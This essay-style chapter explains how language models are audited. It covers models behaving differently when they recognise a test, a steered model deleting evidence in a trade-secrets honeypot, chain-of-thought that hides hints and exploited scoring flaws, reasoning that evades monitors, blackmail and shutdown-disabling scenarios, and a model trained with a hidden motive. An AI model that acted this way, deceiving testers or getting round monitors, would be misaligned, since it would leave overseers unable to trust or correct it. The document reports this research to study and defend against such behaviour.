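A lender can test its model by trying 20 values of each of the 50 features it uses. This doesn't work for a language model, because its input can be any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, and a model that works as an agent may read many thousands of tokens. Sensible behaviour is also harder to define. A higher income should never raise an applicant's risk of default, but no such rule covers a model that reads a company's emails and decides what to do about them. Testers therefore write scenarios, run the model in them and judge what it does.

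A language model may also behave differently in a test than in use if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may recognize a test because test scenarios often look contrived and its training data includes plenty of writing about AI safety tests. The effect can resemble that of the classifier built to hide its use of race from LIME and SHAP, but here the difference in behavior can arise without anyone designing it.

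Suppose a model treats a share $a$ of its cases as tests. If it misbehaves at rate $r_1$ in those cases and $r_0$ in the others, its overall rate is

$$a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If it mistakes 5% of its ordinary work for a test, the rate in use will be 9.5%.

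Testers who discard every transcript in which the model mentions a test can still underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. Suppose the model recognises 80 out of 100 scenarios as tests but mentions this in only 50. The remaining 50 transcripts contain two cases of misbehaviour, or 4%, which is less than half the rate in use.

### No misaligned actions in 100 scenarios

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a test in which a simulated user kept abandoning political opinions as soon as the model questioned them. The model objected that people don't change their minds like that, and added, "I think you're testing me". Such remarks or refusals appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor, an AI agent that sets up scenarios and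 plays the other characters.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. The ability was apparently not new, but Sonnet 4.5 used it more often without prompting.

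One experiment used 100 "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to take misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to its developers' intentions. In one, the model works for a company that has been sharing trade secrets with students. It learns from emails that an inspection will uncover its part in this, and it can delete the evidence. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took none, but more than 80% of the time it mentioned that it might be in a test.

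Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what the model would do if it took the scenarios for real:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. On the test scenarios, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text had become more active. On ordinary documents, little had changed.
2. They collected 14 patterns of activations that might be involved in recognising a test. Ten were autoencoder features. They made the other four by running the model on pairs of contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracting one set of activations from the other.
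3. They ran the honeypots again while weakening one pattern at a time. If $h$ is the model's list of activations at some token and $v$ is the pattern, they replaced $h$ with $h - sv$ at every token. They chose the strength $s$ by trial and error, since a small value had no effect and a large one made the model write nonsense.
4. They repeated the procedure with ten features picked at random, to find out whether any disturbance of this size would cause misbehaviour.

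Weakening any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests less often. Weakening some of them also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1% to 5% of the scenarios and at most in 8% or 9%. In the trade-secrets scenario, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Weakening the random features reduced mentions of tests less and led to no misaligned actions.

The effect depended on the type of scenario:

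| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with a pattern weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

### What the 8% means

If the honeypots had been a fair sample of real situations, zero failures in 100 would have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 3%. The altered model failed more often than that, so the absence of failures could not support this conclusion. Discarding the responses that mentioned a test would not have helped, because fewer than 20 would have been left, and even 20 scenarios without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

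But 8% isn't the model's true rate of misconduct either. It comes from the most effective of 14 patterns, on scenarios designed to tempt the model. Altering the activations may also have made the model reason less well. In the trade-secrets scenario, it deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when a model misbehaves. Anthropic considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that the patterns contained something about ethics as well as about tests.

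The comparison with Sonnet 4 is uncertain too. Eight failures in 100 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%, so we can't tell from the honeypots whether the altered Sonnet 4.5 did any better than Sonnet 4, which failed 11% of the time. The research scenarios are more encouraging, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of them, far more than Sonnet 4.5 did with any pattern weakened. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for some but not all of the improvement between the two models, which seems right.

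When its awareness of being tested was reduced, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations and did not pursue goals of its own, so these results don't show that it was trying to fool anyone. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may make the model give more weight to its ethical principles. That would be less sinister than deliberate deception, but the tests would still make the model look safer than it is.

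The researchers needed only a few roughly labelled patterns in the model's activations to show that the behavioural result was unreliable. This is important for the grey-box position because they did not know how the model recognised a test or how this changed its behaviour, and Anthropic still describes the mechanism as unknown. The patterns would have been of little use without the scenarios, because nobody could have worked out the rate of misconduct from the activations alone.

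This knowledge was also too limited to rule out other problems, because the researchers could weaken only the patterns they had found. Among 1,000 unaltered responses from an earlier version of the model, the features only weakly predicted which of those that didn't mention a test would be misaligned.

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic declined to publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust the results, according to a passage of the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools examine the audit transcripts and a judge score them. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

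These scores don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is the main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which found almost no estimate of the effect in the system card. Awareness would matter much less if a model behaved the same way whether or not it recognised a test, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its written principles.

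A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat reality as a test. When Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had attacked real computers during security exercises, it found that Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and it acted in ways consistent with having recognised this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm but still took offensive actions, so its written belief was a poor guide to why it acted.

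### What the written reasoning leaves out

A model's chain of thought is the easiest part of its processing to read because it is already in words. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. DeepMind's explanation of why Gemini disabled a shutdown program also began with the model's written reasoning.

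But the chain of thought is text that the model generates, not a record of its calculations, so it can omit what determined the answer. In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had presumably caused the switch. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

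They also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring that let a wrong answer earn full marks. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an apparently honest argument for a wrong answer.

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued later that year that a chain of thought is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. A person can multiply 6 by 7 silently but needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and the paper then shows most of the work. By this argument, written reasoning is a poor guide to small biases but a better guide to long, complicated plans. Models are becoming able to do more without writing, which reduces the protection that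 reading their reasoning gives.

Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI measures "monitorability", roughly how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. Astra's system card describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

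According to OpenAI, the finding that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor while giving people less evidence of why. But if people can read less of the reasoning, they have to rely more on behavioural tests, which are less reliable when the model recognises that it is being tested.

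### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one small example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the answers and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public service. But when it did work, the chain of thought left out the most important influence on the answer.

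Their natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it rewrites activations as a few short paragraphs instead of a list of active features. The method uses two more language models, both made from copies of the one under study:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
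2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to make the distance smaller, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small distances.

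In symbols, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $V(h)$ is the verbalizer's description and $R$ is the reconstructor. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check directly whether a description of an activation is right, because nobody knows what the activation stands for. The reconstructor provides an indirect check. If the description had left out most of the information, the reconstructor could not rebuild the numbers.

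The formula does not require the description to be readable, and in some early experiments the verbalizer produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

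Success is measured against a crude method that always guesses the average activation. The descriptions removed 60% to 80% of that method's error.

### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used the method to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered an English question in Russian or another foreign language. When the researchers read the descriptions for one of these conversations, they found references to Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

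In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum and rigged its calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the calculator's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own answer. Words about deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to mislead anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, also showed that the earlier answer outweighed the calculator's.

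The method also detected evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so. In one case, its reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations contained the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

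Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then applied the method to 16 sets of tests. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of these tokens referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in ten of the 16 sets, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. They also examined 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work. Only two counted as aware, and in both the user was designing tests.

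The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, a rule that flags a response when any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test would flag about 5% of all responses. The comparisons are more convincing, because the measure rose or fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal signs of a test. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the test questions to look more like real requests. They recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate the probability that a model recognises one.

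The hardest trial was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motive. They gave it a made-up Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate. The researchers taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. AI agents then investigated the model to find out what connected its odd habits.

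Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data. Earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, had not reliably made this possible. The sparse autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for instance, but not for the idea that linked the habits. However, the natural language autoencoder didn't help agents discover many more of the habits, and when they could search the documents that contained the fake study, a simple search worked well without it.

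### Why a plausible description may be false

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Training can leave such mistakes in place because it rewards the verbalizer for how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation, not for whether the description is true. If the reconstructor turns "a Korean chronicle" and the title of a particular chronicle into nearly the same numbers, naming the wrong chronicle barely lowers the reward. False statements were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

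Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a statement about the general theme of a text is more likely to be right than one about a name or a quotation, and that a statement that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be right than one that appears once. They tested both rules of thumb on statements about the input, which anyone can check against the original text. Nobody can check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" this way, and the rules may work less well for such statements.

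The verbalizer is also a large language model that nobody fully understands. It could draw conclusions from an activation that the original model never drew, and describe them as if they were the original model's. Durán and Jongsma's objection to explaining one opaque algorithm with another therefore applies. The best answer is to test the descriptions by experiment. In the odd-number example, the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had identified something that influenced the answer.

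An experiment like this supports one description in one case. Without one, the description is a hypothesis, however fluent. The researchers mostly use the tool to suggest explanations, which they then check by other means. The tool may also miss things, because a model could store some information in a form that it can't express in words.

### Monitors for models in use

An audit takes place before release, while a monitor checks a model as people use it. Some monitors use the model's actions or its chain of thought, and others use its activations. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

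One obstacle is the amount of computation required. The version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens. They consider this impractical for anything much longer. A monitor could describe only a sample of tokens, but it would then miss brief signs of trouble. If 20 of the 10,000 tokens show a problem and the monitor samples 50 at random, it has about a 10% chance of catching any of them. This seems to have happened in the blackmail tests, where the sampled descriptions showed evaluation awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did.

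False alarms are less of a problem if an alarm only leads to a closer look. A reviewer who reads that a model is hiding something can check the transcript and drop the matter if the description was wrong. Treating the absence of alarms as proof that nothing is wrong would be much riskier.

### Putting an audit together

Anthropic combined these kinds of evidence when it assessed Sonnet 4.5 before release. The automated auditor ran more than 600 investigations of set scenarios and 30 in which it could look for anything worrying. Other AI models graded the transcripts. A filter rejected some of the least believable scenarios, which reduced the signs of evaluation awareness. For one set of comparisons, Anthropic also used other companies' models as auditors and graders, in case Claude models graded each other too leniently.

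Two outside organisations also tested the model. Apollo Research, a non-profit, found no strategic deception on its tests, compared with up to 12% for other models. But the model's reasoning clearly mentioned being tested 58% of the time, and in at least some cases the model was more likely to behave honestly when it mentioned this. Apollo could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained the good result.

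Anthropic also had evidence from outside the tests. Its staff used early versions for ordinary programming, and another model checked about 10% of the actions. The early versions occasionally wrote code with weak security settings or published changes that nobody had asked for, but they did not try to hide it in the cases the monitor caught. The researchers also reviewed behaviour during training and found no clear examples of unprompted deception. Evidence from ordinary work is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness because the work doesn't look like a test. But it reveals little about the rare, high-stakes situations that extreme scenarios are written to examine.

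The system card for Mythos 5.2 covers similar topics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists parts of the card, including those on behaviour during training and pilot use, automated audits, escapes from restricted test environments, testing by the UK institute, the model's internals and its ability to evade monitoring.

Using several sources of evidence is better than using one, but how much better depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose that reading the chain of thought misses 30% of serious faults and reading the activations misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, the two methods together miss only 12%. If the second method misses every fault that the first does, they still miss 30%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the real one for a new model, because nobody has a full list of its faults.

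Researchers can get some idea of how well their audits work by testing them on models with deliberately planted faults. In January 2026 Anthropic audited models trained to sabotage the company, and reported that its methods could catch an overt saboteur. That was a reasonable start, but a model that misbehaves openly is much easier to catch than one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

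Developers warn against reading too much into a clean audit. After publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses audit results to argue that a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is unlikely, but it also lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. The report therefore separately assesses whether monitoring and restrictions on what the models can do would prevent a catastrophe if the audits had missed such a fault, and concludes that this is "somewhat likely".
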